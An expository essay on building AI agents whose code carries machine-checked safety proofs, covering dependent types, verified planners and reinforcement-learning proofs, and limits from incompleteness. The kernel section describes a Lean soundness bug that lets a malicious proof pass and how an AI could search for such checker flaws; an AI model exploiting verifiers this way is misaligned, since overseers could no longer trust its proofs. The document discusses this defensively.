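# Correct-by-construction agents and the limits of making code its own safety proof

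## Programs whose types state what they guarantee

Correct-by-construction programming means developing a program and a proof about it together, with a compiler that rejects any version lacking the proof. A correct-by-construction agent would be an AI system written this way. It would take in observations and choose actions, and its source code would contain a machine-checked proof that some harmful action never occurs. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs somebody thought to try, a proof covers every run, provided that it proves the right statement about the right object. Most of the difficulty with the idea lies in meeting those two conditions.

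A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. The specifications that matter most here are *safety properties*, which Leslie Lamport first described in 1977. Informally, a safety property rules out some bad event. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. They model a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states σ = s₀s₁s₂…, and a property P as a set of such runs. P is a safety property when

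> for every run σ outside P there is a number i such that, for every continuation β, the run σᵢβ is also outside P,

where σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ. A violation therefore happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing that comes later can undo it. A *liveness property* requires instead that something good eventually happen, for instance that every request get an answer. No finite stretch of a run can violate that, because the answer might still come. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The everyday word "safe" covers both: an ambulance service that never sends out a vehicle breaks no speed limit.

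### Proofs as values

A *type* is a label, such as `Integer` or `Text`, that a programming language attaches to values. A compiler uses these labels to reject a program that would, for example, divide a name by seven. A function that takes an integer and returns text has the type `Integer → Text`, which guarantees that the result is text but not which text it is. A *dependent type* can refer to values, so a programmer can define a type for lists with *n* entries or for numbers no greater than 5. Such types can express theorems because of a correspondence between logic and computing.

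In 1934 Haskell Curry observed that the type of a function, A → B, can be read as the proposition "A implies B", and that the type of any given function is then a provable proposition. William Howard took this much further in a manuscript that circulated from 1969 but was not published until 1980. He matched each logical connective with a way of building data, and the simplification of a proof with the running of a program. He also proposed new types, called dependent types, to match "for every" and "there is". Nicolaas de Bruijn had independently reached similar ideas in a system called Automath. Wadler's *Propositions as Types* describes how Howard's ideas led to Per Martin-Löf's type theory and to the Calculus of Constructions, from which the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) developed. A proof assistant is software in which people or machines write proofs that a computer checks.

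| In logic | In a program |
|---|---|
| a proposition | a type |
| a proof of the proposition | a value of that type |
| A and B | a pair of a value of A and a value of B |
| A or B | a value of A or of B, with a tag recording which |
| A implies B | a function from A to B |
| for every x, P(x) | a function that takes any x and returns a value of P(x) |
| there is an x with P(x) | a pair of some x and a value of P(x) |

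Proving a theorem then amounts to writing a program of the matching type, and checking the proof amounts to type checking. (A program that loops forever could pose as a proof of anything, so proof assistants insist on *total* programs, which always finish or keep producing output.)

Paulson (2023) argues in *Propositions as types* that the principle failed as a basis for real proofs when it was first tried, in Automath, and that all the main proof assistants now keep propositions and types separate. De Bruijn's example of the logarithm in Automath illustrates the problem. The function takes a number and a proof that the number is positive, so one writes log(3, p), where p proves 3 > 0. A different proof q could then give a different logarithm of 3. Treating all proofs of the same proposition as equal prevents this, but it requires treating propositions differently from other types. Paulson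 concludes that dependent types can do without propositions as types. The disagreement matters little for building an agent, because both sides keep functions like log that can't be called without the required proof.

### A speed controller

Suppose a small vehicle must never receive a speed command above 5 in either direction. The type below pairs a number with a proof that it is within this limit, and the function clamps the speed the driver requests.

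```
SafeSpeed = a pair (v, p) where
    v is an integer
    p is a proof that -5 ≤ v and v ≤ 5

control : Integer → SafeSpeed
control(request) =
    if request > 5         then (5,  proof by arithmetic)
    else if request < -5   then (-5, proof by arithmetic)
    else                   (request, proof from the two failed tests)
```

In the first branch, the compiler only has to confirm that 5 lies between −5 and 5. The last branch is harder to check because `request` could be any of eleven numbers. But the program reaches that branch only after both tests have failed, so the compiler knows that request ≤ 5 and request ≥ −5, and together these facts are the required proof. If the programmer mistypes the first test as `request > 50`, the compiler knows only that request ≤ 50 and request ≥ −5 in the last branch, which does not imply request ≤ 5. No proof exists, so the program does not compile,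 and the mistake is caught without anyone having to think of testing an input such as 23.

If the function that drives the motor accepts only a `SafeSpeed`, no other part of the program can pass it an unchecked number. While the vehicle moves, the program still makes the comparisons with 5 but does not check the proofs. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) points out that a proof needs checking only once, during development, and adds nothing to the running time.

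A related kind of type, the *refinement type*, leaves the proof out of the source code. The programmer restricts an ordinary type with a condition, as in `{v : Integer | -5 ≤ v ≤ 5}`, and an automatic solver looks for the proof. The solver succeeds immediately on a bound like this one, but the approach is less convenient for larger programs. According to slides from the Lean proof assistant project (Lean, 2026), the solver Z3 caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but proofs of whole programs were too brittle because minor edits to the code broke them.

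Here is another controller.

```
idle : Integer → SafeSpeed
idle(request) = (0, proof by arithmetic)
```

It has the same type as `control` and also compiles. A controller that answers a request for 5 with −5 would too, because the type guarantees only the bound. The Computer Things newsletter *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020) makes the general claim that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. This is slightly too strong, because the newsletter also classifies "respond within 100 milliseconds" as a safety property, on the grounds that a missed deadline is an identifiable moment, and an idle system misses the deadline.

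The programmer can ask for more:

```
control : (request : Integer) → a pair (v, p) where
    v is an integer
    p is a proof that -5 ≤ v ≤ 5, and that
        if -5 ≤ request ≤ 5 then v = request
```

The type of the result now depends on the argument, which corresponds to "for every request" in the table. `idle` no longer compiles. The clamp still does, but so does a controller that responds to a request for 200 by reversing at full permitted speed.

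For some tasks, a type can fully specify the correct answer. In *QED at Large*, a survey of software verification, Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020) build a function that decides whether a string matches a text pattern. Its type requires, for every pattern and string, a proof either that they match or that they do not, so a function that always returned "no" would not type-check. The researchers acknowledge that they may still have made mistakes, and suggest connecting the function to a separately developed library about such patterns. Choosing what to prove is harder for an agent's good conduct, which, unlike text patterns, has no agreed mathematical definition.

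### Where the proof sits

In `control` the proof is part of the program. A proof can also be sent alongside the program, an approach George Necula and Peter Lee devised for untrusted code. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), an operating system publishes a safety policy and accepts outside code only with a proof that the code obeys it. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the full mechanism. The receiver uses its policy and the incoming machine code to derive a logical formula that, if true, ensures the code is safe to run. It then checks that the attached proof proves that formula. An altered program either fails this check or passes it and is still safe, so an attacker gains nothing by tampering.

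Necula tried the scheme on packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and pick out the network messages an application wants. Filters written by hand in assembly language, with proofs attached, ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the standard interpreted language, which checks memory accesses at run time. But somebody has to supply the facts that stay true on each pass through a loop, and Necula doubted that the method would work for programs of realistic length unless compilers could produce the proofs. The party that bears the risk writes the policy, which makes this part of the design well suited to untrusted agents of any size.

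The oldest approach is to prove something about a program after it is written. Tony Hoare's 1969 logic supplies rules for proving statements of the form {P} S {Q}, which mean that if P holds before the program S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds at the end. One could verify an ordinary clamp this way and arrive at the same theorem that `SafeSpeed` expresses. But if someone later edits the code and breaks the proof, a dependently typed program does not compile, and a receiver of proof-carrying code rejects the new version. A separate proof remains true of the old version, so a person has to notice that it no longer matches the code.

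Edsger Dijkstra also objected to proving programs correct afterwards because someone still has to write them. *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (Dijkstra, 1968) instead derives the program from its specification. In its example, one process fills a buffer and another empties it, and the number of items in the buffer, n, must satisfy n ≥ 0 at all times. Adding an item cannot break this requirement, because n ≥ 0 implies n + 1 ≥ 0. Removing an item can, unless n ≥ 1 beforehand, so the requirement leads to a line of the program that waits until n ≥ 1 before removing anything. Dijkstra added that "derive" did not mean "derive automatically", and that all non-trivial programming still needed invention.

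Niklaus Wirth gave the approach its best-known form in a 1971 paper, reprinted as Wirth (1978), *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement*, which treats programming as a sequence of design decisions that split tasks into subtasks and data into data structures. The approach's weak point was proving programs correct. When Dijkstra began promoting it, Hoare's method was the only one available for structured programs, and a later history, *Correct by construction* (2018), reports that programmers found it difficult to use in practice. The reasoning was also done on paper, so it could not stop a wrong program from compiling.

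Proof assistants removed that last obstacle, and they kept something of Dijkstra's way of working. Selsam and colleagues show it with a program for the derivative of log(1 + eˣ). Their draft returns 1/(1 + eˣ), which is wrong. When they try to prove it right in Lean, the goal shrinks step by step to

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ),

which nobody can prove, and whose right-hand side is the program they should have written.

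### The kernel

Proofs about real programs are long, and people write few of the steps by hand. Search programs called tactics, and increasingly AI systems, fill in the rest. Nobody has to trust these tools, because a small program called the *kernel* checks the finished proof against the rules of the logic. In *Lean*, de Moura gives the example of proving that 3 is odd, which requires supplying a number k with 3 = 2k + 1. Whether a student or a very large search supplies k = 2, the kernel rejects the proof, since 2 · 2 + 1 is 5. Ringer and colleagues call this design rule the de Bruijn criterion, which requires a proof assistant to output proofs that a small checker can verify.

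The kernel is part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold for the running system. The trusted base rarely consists of the kernel alone. According to a guide to Lean's type checking by the developer ammkrn, a proof about a program requires trusting only the kernel, but extending the proof to the compiled program also requires trusting the compiler.

Kernels have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar found that Lean's kernel mishandled an unusual kind of data type, so a malicious program could make it accept a proof of False, from which any theorem follows. According to the release note from Lean (2026), the attack worked even against *comparator*, Lean's tool for judging suspicious proofs. An independent kernel called nanoda did not share the bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Kumar used the Lean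 flaw to write a mock proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, everyone who reviewed the mock proof, including the AI model Claude, could see that it was a cheat. The post's author is betting that within a year a bogus proof of this sort will get past both human and AI reviewers.

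How much this matters depends on who writes the proofs. An honest author is unlikely to hit such a flaw by accident, and the defences are improving. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports that an effort to verify parts of the kernel in Lean itself has already exposed another soundness bug. But an AI system could find a flaw by searching for any input the checker will accept. Lean's reference manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones, and it lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for the strictest procedure. In that procedure, a person writes the theorem in a trusted file, the untrusted proof runs in a sandbox, and several independently written kernels check the result. This still assumes, among other things, that the person stated the theorem correctly. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a guide from the makers of F*, another proof-oriented language,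 adds that AI agents can now produce verified software on a scale far beyond what people can review. People may soon read only the theorem statements.

### Code and learned parameters

`control` consists entirely of code that a person can read. A neural network does not. Its program text is short:

```
network(parameters, x) =
    for each layer (W, b) in parameters:
        x = squash(W · x + b)
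    return x
```

Each W is a table of numbers, each b is a list of numbers, and `squash` is a simple fixed function. Training sets the numbers, called the *learned parameters*, and a large model has billions of them. The same few lines of code can recognise faces or steer a car, depending on the parameters.

Suppose a network with a single input and no squashing function sets the speed to v = w · x + b, where x is the distance to the next vehicle, between 0 and 100. With w = 0 and b = 0, this is the idle controller again. With w = 1000 and b = 0, it commands a speed of 100,000 on an open road, where x = 100. The program text is the same in both cases, so any theorem that follows from the text alone must be true of both. One can therefore prove from the text that the program finishes and returns one number, but not that v stays below 5.

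One way around this is to use a dependent type, which can mention particular parameters. For w = 0.05 and b = 0, the bound does hold at every distance up to 100. But somebody has to establish that by calculation for those parameters, and the calculation grows with the network. Alternatively, the programmer can round the output and pass it through `control`. The result then has type `SafeSpeed` whatever the trained parameters are, but the type doesn't guarantee that the car brakes in time.

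Verifying the training program does not guarantee good behaviour either. Selsam and colleagues list noisy data, a poor choice of model, an inadequate search strategy and numerical instability as causes of bad behaviour in machine learning, and any of them can cause it even when the code has no errors.

An implementation is a *witness* to a property if a checker can confirm the property from the program and its proof, without running the program. The clamp, for example, is a witness to its speed limit. An agent that poses a serious safety concern also makes plans, acts on what it has learned, and may eventually write the program that replaces it, in an environment that its source code only partly describes. Which safety properties of such an agent can its implementation witness?

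## Planning agents proved correct in a dependently typed language

The easiest kind of agent to build this way learns nothing and plans by calculation. It uses a *world model*, a formal description of the situations that can arise, the actions the agent can take in each, and the possible results of those actions. People write both the model and the planning code, so the agent has no learned parameters that a proof could fail to cover.

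Botta, Jansson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Decision Problems, Dependent Types and Generic Solutions*, built a general planner of this kind in the dependently typed language Idris. Their main interest was climate policy, where governments choose emission levels without knowing exactly how the climate will respond. They treat this as a *sequential decision problem*. At each step a decision-maker observes a *state* and selects a *control*, the system moves to a new state, and the decision-maker collects a *reward*. The aim is to collect the largest total over a fixed number of steps. To describe a particular problem, a programmer starts with four definitions:

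```
State  : (t : Nat) → Type
Ctrl   : (t : Nat) → (x : State t) → Type
step   : (t : Nat) → (x : State t) → (y : Ctrl t x) → M (State (t+1))
reward : (t : Nat) → (x : State t) → (y : Ctrl t x) → State (t+1) → Number
```

Here `t` is the step number, and `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 up. The type of controls depends on the state, so a program that selects a control that isn't available in the current state will not compile. `M` describes the uncertainty in a control's result, which can be exactly one next state, a list of possible next states, or a finite probability distribution over them. `M` has to be a *monad*, which here means that a program can treat a certain outcome as a special case of an uncertain one and can combine nested layers of uncertainty into one. This let Botta and colleagues write one planner and one proof for all of these cases.

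### Viability

A control that the current state offers can still lead to a state that offers none. To keep the agent out of such dead ends, the framework uses a notion of *viability*:

> Every state is viable for 0 steps. A state x is viable for n + 1 steps exactly when some control y available in x can lead only to states that are viable for n steps.

Every state at step 0 is *reachable*, and so is every state that some control can produce from a reachable one. The planner saves work by ignoring unreachable states.

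A *policy* is a rule that picks a control in each state. Its type resembles `SafeSpeed`, in that it pairs a value with a proof about that value:

```
GoodCtrl t n x = a pair (y, p) where
    y is a control in Ctrl t x
    p is a proof that every state y can lead to is viable for n steps

Policy t (n+1) =
    (x : State t) → Reachable x → Viable (n+1) x → GoodCtrl t n x
```

A policy for step t, with n + 1 steps to go, returns a control and evidence that the agent can complete the n steps that follow. The policy needs to be defined only for states that are reachable and viable for n + 1 steps.

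For example, an agent could be on a line with positions 0 to 3. At 0 and 1 it may stay or move right, at 2 it must move right, and at 3 it has no move. Every control has one certain result.

| Position | Controls | Viable for 1 step | For 2 steps | For 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay, right | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | stay, right | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | right | yes | no | no |
| 3 | none | no | no | no |

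Position 2 is not viable for two steps because its only move leads to 3, where the agent is stuck. Positions 0 and 1 are viable for any number of steps, since the agent can always stay.

Suppose the agent is at position 1 with 3 steps to go, and a programmer writes a policy that moves right. The policy must supply a value of type `GoodCtrl t 2 1`, whose second part proves that position 2 is viable for 2 steps. The table shows that it is not, so no proof exists and the policy does not compile. A policy that stays would compile, because position 1 is viable for 2 steps. With only 2 steps to go, moving right from position 1 would also compile, because position 2 is viable for the 1 remaining step.

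The definition of viability counts every possible outcome, however unlikely. Suppose an agent trying to stay at position 1 slips to position 2 once in a million attempts. Both controls at position 1 can then lead to position 2, so position 1 is no longer viable for three steps and the compiler rejects any three-step plan from there. Botta and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny disturbance can make a solvable problem unsolvable in this way, and they leave open how to relax the definition. Almost any failure of a physical machine has some small probability, so the definition could leave such a machine with no viable states.

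### Backward induction

Viability narrows the choice of controls but does not determine the best one. The framework finds it with Richard Bellman's *backward induction*, which solves the last step first and works towards the beginning. Suppose each step on the line earns a reward equal to the number of the position where the agent arrives. The table gives the best control and the largest total reward the agent can still collect.

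| Steps to go | At position 0 | At position 1 | At position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, 1 | right, 2 | right, 3 |
| 2 | right, 3 | right, 5 | not viable |
| 3 | right, 6 | stay, 6 | not viable |

With 2 steps to go at position 1, for instance, staying earns 1 now and 2 later, while moving right earns 2 now and 3 later. With 3 steps to go, moving right from position 1 would also earn more immediately than staying, but the type excludes it. The best plan from there is to stay, then move right twice, for 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

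Bellman's principle explains why this procedure works. Let ps be an optimal sequence of policies for the last n steps, and let p be the best policy to put in front of ps. Then the longer sequence p :: ps is optimal too. To prove it, take any rival sequence p′ :: ps′ and compare values from the same starting state:

value(p′ :: ps′) ≤ value(p′ :: ps) ≤ value(p :: ps).

The first inequality holds because ps does at least as well as ps′ from every state that p′ can lead to, and the second because p is the best policy to put in front of ps. The empty policy sequence is trivially optimal, so applying the principle n times gives an optimal plan for n steps.

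Idris checks this proof, but the proof depends on parts that the user must supply. When the next state is uncertain, a plan has many possible totals, and the user chooses a *measure* that turns them into one number, such as the expected value or the worst case. The first inequality requires the measure to be monotone, so that improving some outcomes never lowers the result. The user must also provide a function that finds the best control in each state, along with tests for viability and reachability, and show that all of these meet their specifications. The framework lets a confident user *postulate* a specification instead of proving it. The compiler accepts postulates without evidence, so a false one can void the optimality guarantee without causing an error message.

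The planner returns a plain sequence of policies, and a separate lemma proves that this sequence is always optimal. The only proof the policies themselves contain is evidence of viability.

Viability can express a safety property if the programmer gives every harmful state an empty set of controls. Suppose position 3 is the edge of a loading dock. The optimal three-step plan from position 0 moves right three times and goes over the edge. The type permits this because every state, even a harmful one, is viable for 0 steps. The programmer could have the agent plan four steps and carry out only three, but the best such plan leaves the agent at position 2, where its only move is over the edge. A lasting guarantee needs a set of states that the agent can stay inside forever, which here is {0, 1}. In a small, unchanging world, the programmer can find such a set by computing the viable states for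 more and more steps until the set stops shrinking. The framework, however, takes a fixed number of steps as input.

### An independent definition of optimal

In *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction*, Brede and Botta (2020) identified and closed a gap in the 2017 theorem. The theorem shows that a plan maximises a value function that, at each step, adds the current reward to the value of each possible future and then applies the measure. But this function is part of the algorithm, whereas control theory textbooks define the goal independently, by following every possible course of events to its end, adding up the rewards along each, and applying the measure once to the totals. The two calculations agree for expected values, but Botta and colleagues had allowed any monotone measure, and monotonicity alone does not guarantee that they agree.

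Brede and Botta show the difference with a toy climate that is either Good or Bad. Low emissions keep a Good climate Good and may repair a Bad one. High emissions keep a Bad climate Bad and may spoil a Good one. Low emissions earn 3 if the next state is Good and 1 if it is Bad, and High emissions earn 2 and 0. From a Good start, the choices High, Low, High can unfold in five ways, with totals of 7, 5, 5, 3 and 1. If the measure is the sum, the textbook definition gives 21. The step-by-step function gives

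(2 + (3 + (2 + 0))) + (0 + ((3 + (2 + 0)) + (1 + 0))) = 13,

because it counts a reward once even when several courses of events share it. The sum is a monotone measure, so the 2017 theorem applied to it.

Brede and Botta prove, again in Idris, that the two calculations agree if the measure meets these conditions:

- The measure of a single certain outcome is that outcome.
- Measuring groups of outcomes first, and then measuring the results, gives the same answer as measuring all the outcomes together.
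- Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the measure.

The expected value, the worst case and the best case pass. The sum fails the last condition. The plain average of a list, which the original framework allowed, fails the condition about groups. The average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, but averaging 1 with the average of 2 and 3 gives 1.75. The original proof was valid, but its statement used the planner's own definition of "optimal", which a type checker cannot detect.

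### Planning without a last step

Many agents have no natural last step. The usual remedy is a *discount factor* λ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward k steps away by λᵏ and so keeps infinite totals finite. The model is then normally a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Bellman's operator L takes an estimate v of what each state is worth and improves it by looking one step ahead:

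(Lv)(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(s, a) + λ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. If two estimates differ by at most d in any state, then after one application of L they differ by at most λd. Repeating the operation therefore leads to the same final values v\* from any starting estimate, a method called *value iteration*.

*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) gave the first machine-checked proof that value iteration converges to the values of an optimal policy, for models with finitely many states. The proof was written in Coq and compared only *stationary* policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. The paper also covered *policy iteration*, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The researchers were motivated by earlier work on safe reinforcement learning, which had proved that an agent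 obeys certain constraints but had not proved the learning algorithm itself correct.

CertRL contains theorems about these algorithms but no efficient programs. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022) used about 13,000 lines of Isabelle to verify backward induction and four methods for problems without a last step, then generated executable code. They also repaired a standard textbook's treatment of Gauss-Seidel value iteration, a variant that uses each new estimate as soon as it is available. The textbook proof assumes without argument that a best decision rule exists at each stage. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved that it does, and they had to change the last step of the algorithm to obtain the error bound.

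The programs were tested on 47 problems from a 2018 planning competition, with a four-hour limit for each. Verified value iteration solved 24 of them using exact fractions, which grow longer with every iteration. With ordinary floating-point numbers it solved 41, compared with 35 for value iteration in PRISM, an established unverified tool. But rounding errors can accumulate in floating-point arithmetic, so the 41 answers come without a guarantee.

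### Checking the answer of an untrusted planner

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz recovered most of the lost speed by leaving the bulk of the work to an unverified program. It computes an estimate v in floating point and passes it to the verified program, which in the simplest case applies L once, in exact arithmetic. If every state's value changes by less than

ε(1 − λ) / 2λ,

then the policy that looks best according to v is within ε of optimal, no matter where v came from. In the experiments λ was 0.95 and ε was 0.05, so the largest permitted change was about 0.0013. Depending on the verified method, this combination solved up to 40 of the 47 problems. The estimate v serves as a *certificate*, meaning data from an untrusted tool that lets a simpler checker confirm a claim.

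Certificates also help with models that are too large to list state by state. A ring of 4 computers, each either working or broken, has 16 states, while a ring of 40 has about a trillion. A *factored* model describes only how each computer's condition depends on its own and its neighbour's. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024), in *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, verified a planner for such models that estimates a state's worth as a weighted sum of simple functions, for example one per computer. An outside solver handles the optimisation problems that arise, and a verified checker confirms its solutions. If the weights settle down, the planner comes with the guarantee

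(1 − λ) · (largest error in the estimated values) ≤ 2λ · err,

where err is the largest gap between the estimate and the result of looking one step ahead. The planner can compute err without visiting every state. At λ = 0.95, however, the true error may be up to 38 times err, so a proved bound can still be too loose to be useful.

Symbolic planners, which search for a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal, fit the same scheme. In *Proof-Carrying Plans*, Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues translate problems from the planning language PDDL into types in Agda, a dependently typed language. A plan becomes a program that type-checks only if it solves the problem. In their example, blocks a, b and c lie on a table, and a robot has to stack a on b and b on c. An ordinary planner outputs four actions: pick up b, put it on c, pick up a, and put it on b.

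Agda checks this plan by tracking a list of facts from one action to the next. Picking up b requires that the hand is empty, that b is on the table, and that b is *clear*, with nothing on top of it. Afterwards the robot is holding b, its hand is not empty, and b is no longer on the table. All other facts, including the position of c, stay the same. The plan type-checks if the current list meets each action's requirements and the final list contains the goal. If the planner had proposed putting a on b first, b would not be clear when the robot had to pick it up, and the plan would not type-check.

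The check depends on how the programmer describes the actions. In this example, picking up b leaves b marked as clear, and putting b on c requires only that the robot is holding b and that c is clear. The Agda version includes only the four actions that the plan uses. If someone added a "put b on b" action following the same pattern, a plan to stack b on top of itself would type-check.

### Learning the values from experience

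All of these planners receive the world model in advance. In reinforcement learning an agent instead estimates the worth of actions from experience. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved in Lean that two early learning methods converge, partly because published convergence proofs in this field have contained serious errors. One of the methods, *Q-learning*, keeps a table with an estimate q(s, a) for each state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent updates one entry:

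q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [ r + λ · max q(s′, b) − q(s, a) ],

where the maximum is over the next actions b, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Zhang shows that with probability 1 the whole table converges to the true optimal values. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and step sizes that shrink as 1/(t + 2)^ν for some ν between 2/3 and 1. The agent must also follow a fixed policy while it learns, under which it can get from any state and action to any other.

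That last assumption is awkward for safety, because an agent that meets it keeps trying every action in every state forever, including the harmful ones. The theorem does not cover an agent that avoids some action altogether, or one that can do irreversible damage. It also leaves out agents that act on what they have learned so far, because it assumes a fixed policy. The theorem concerns only the limit, and Zhang has not yet formalised any bound on how accurate the table is after a given number of steps.

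### Size, horizon and reward

Proofs about even small problems can be long. To solve what they call toy problems, Botta and colleagues had to write their own library of non-negative fractions, among other things. Lean now has much larger libraries, and AI models can do much of the writing. Even so, the proof in *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026), which Claude produced under a mathematician's guidance, is about 3,700 lines long and covers one game. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a framework that includes decision processes and a small grid world inside Lean, but the proof does not cover external simulators.

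The running time is a harder limit. Botta and colleagues say their proved version of backward induction is often computationally intractable. They also offer a version that stores intermediate results in a table, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but it has no machine-checked proof. They suggest testing it against the proved version on small problems. The verified solvers in Isabelle can handle models with millions of transitions, but a robot that tracks ten objects, each in one of a hundred places, faces 10²⁰ states. Designers of such systems often use neural networks, whose lack of rigorous guarantees remains a major barrier to deployment, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026).

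Discounting removes the fixed horizon, but it also gives distant harm little weight. With a discount factor of λ = 0.95, a loss of 1,000 a hundred steps from now weighs about as much as a loss of 6 today. A planner can be provably optimal and still accept that loss for a small early gain.

The reward matters even more. Vajjha and colleagues illustrate CertRL with a turtle on a grid of 25 squares. It gains 1 for each star and 2 for reaching the green square, loses 10 on a red square, and a quarter of the time moves in the opposite direction to the one it chose. A turtle that steps away from a neighbouring red square therefore lands on it with probability 1/4. The optimal policy accepts that risk whenever the expected gains are large enough, and a heavier penalty only raises the gains required. Viability works differently, because no reward can compensate for a missing proof. If an agent's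 designer wants to forbid something outright, the prohibition belongs in the types, and the reward should only decide among the controls that remain. Either way, the guarantee applies to the transition function as written, which may not match how the world behaves.

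## What computability and incompleteness rule out

Logic would limit even a planner with unlimited time and a perfect world model. Theorems that Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Henry Rice proved between 1931 and 1953 restrict what a proof language can express and what an automatic checker can decide. Several recent papers argue from these theorems that nobody can guarantee the safety of a generally capable agent, but the theorems have much less bearing on a single agent that people write together with its proof.

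### Why a looping program would prove anything

If types are propositions and programs are proofs, a function that calls itself forever is a serious problem:

```
anything : (A : Type) → A
anything(A) = anything(A)
```

The type means "for every proposition A, A is true". A naive type checker would accept the definition because the call on the right-hand side has type A, as the definition requires. The call never returns, but the checker does not run it. So `anything(1 = 0)` would be a proof that 1 = 0, and the pair `(1000, anything(-5 ≤ 1000 and 1000 ≤ 5))` would be a `SafeSpeed`. Lean's developers use the 1 = 0 example to explain why programmers have to pay attention to termination.

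Lean gives programmers several ways to do so. A function may call itself on a smaller part of its input, such as the rest of a list. It may also call itself on other inputs if the programmer proves that the calls must end. Otherwise the programmer can mark the function as *partial*. According to Lean's *Recursive Definitions*, the kernel then treats the function as a constant whose definition it cannot use, and requires only that the result type have at least one value. This requirement excludes `anything`, since the type 1 = 0 has no values. Partial functions still run normally, but almost nothing can be proved about what they return. A designer could write an agent's planner as a partial function and pass its output through `control`. The speed limit would still hold, but nobody could prove in Lean that the planner picks sensible speeds.

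### What a total language leaves out

The ban on endless loops also excludes some programs that always finish. Take any total language and list all its programs that turn one whole number into another, as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. A computer can produce this list by going through all possible texts and keeping those that the type checker accepts. Now define

d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

The function d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 always finishes because every fₙ does, but it is not on the list. If d were f₇, for example, then f₇(7) would equal f₇(7) + 1, which is impossible. The total language therefore cannot express d, although an ordinary programming language easily can.

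The language also lacks its own *evaluator*, a function eval(n, x) that takes a program's number n and an input x and returns fₙ(x). With an evaluator, a programmer could write d(n) as eval(n, n) + 1.

In a discussion among Lean users (Carneiro and Rute, 2024), Carneiro pointed out that Lean accepts any function whose termination the programmer can prove in Lean. Rute used the listing argument to show that some functions always finish although Lean cannot prove it. The function d is an example. Proving that d finishes requires proving that every program Lean accepts finishes, which would also show that Lean's logic contains no contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

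In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) wrote a *self-interpreter*, an interpreter for a language written in that same language, for F-omega. F-omega is a small typed language that is total, meaning that every program finishes, and many researchers had concluded that no total language could contain a self-interpreter. Brown and Palsberg represent each program with a type that depends on the program's type, and the interpreter turns the representation back into the program. The diagonal argument against such an interpreter needs a program that uses the same x both as the representation of a function and as that function's input. In F-omega those two uses generally need different types, so the type checker can reject the program on which the contradiction depends.

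Brown and Palsberg required representations to be fully simplified, and different programs to have different representations. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, replied that practically any total language with numbers and pairs can meet these conditions. One can represent a program by a pair containing its simplified form and a number that identifies the original text. The interpreter then just returns the simplified form. Bauer admitted that this abused the definition, and that his interpreter lacked the good structural properties of Brown and Palsberg's. He thought the field needed a better definition.

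In *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, Ding and Zhang (2024) proposed a definition of a self-interpreter that is closer to ordinary practice. Their interpreter takes a program's text, encoded as a number, checks its types, and returns either the program's simplified form or an error value. All programs now have representations of the same type, so the type checker no longer blocks the diagonal argument. They construct a program that, when applied to its own text, would have to equal its own simplified form with an extra layer around it. This is impossible, so F-omega cannot contain this kind of interpreter, at least if it also has an operation for joining two pieces of program text. They stress that the older theorem, Brown and Palsberg's result and their own do not conflict, because each uses a different definition.

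An agent would need Ding and Zhang's kind of interpreter to predict another agent by running its source code. In a total language, the agent cannot do this for every program and always get the final result. But a total language can express an evaluator that runs the other program for a million steps and reports "no result yet" if that is not enough. Proving the speed limit does not require an evaluator.

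### Agents that run forever

An agent that controls a vehicle should keep going for as long as someone needs it. Total languages allow this through *coinductive types*, whose values can be infinitely deep provided that the program can always produce the next layer in finite time. For example:

```
Agent = a function from Integer to a pair (speed, next) where
    speed is a SafeSpeed
    next is an Agent

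driver : Agent
driver(request) = (control(request), driver)
```

Like `anything`, `driver` refers to itself, but only inside a pair, so it produces a speed before anyone needs the next agent. An endless run of `driver` never contains a speed above 5, because every speed in it is a `SafeSpeed`. In a more elaborate agent, `next` could differ from the present agent and so store information about earlier requests.

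Some computations may run forever without producing a result. Capretta (2005), in *General Recursion via Coinductive Types*, gave them a type with two forms, which can be read as "here is the answer" and "one more step, and then continue". With this type, a total language can express every recursive function, including d and the evaluator. An endless series of steps can have the type "a computation that may produce a proof of 1 = 0", but it is harmless because it never produces the proof. The total language still cannot express the guarantee that d finishes.

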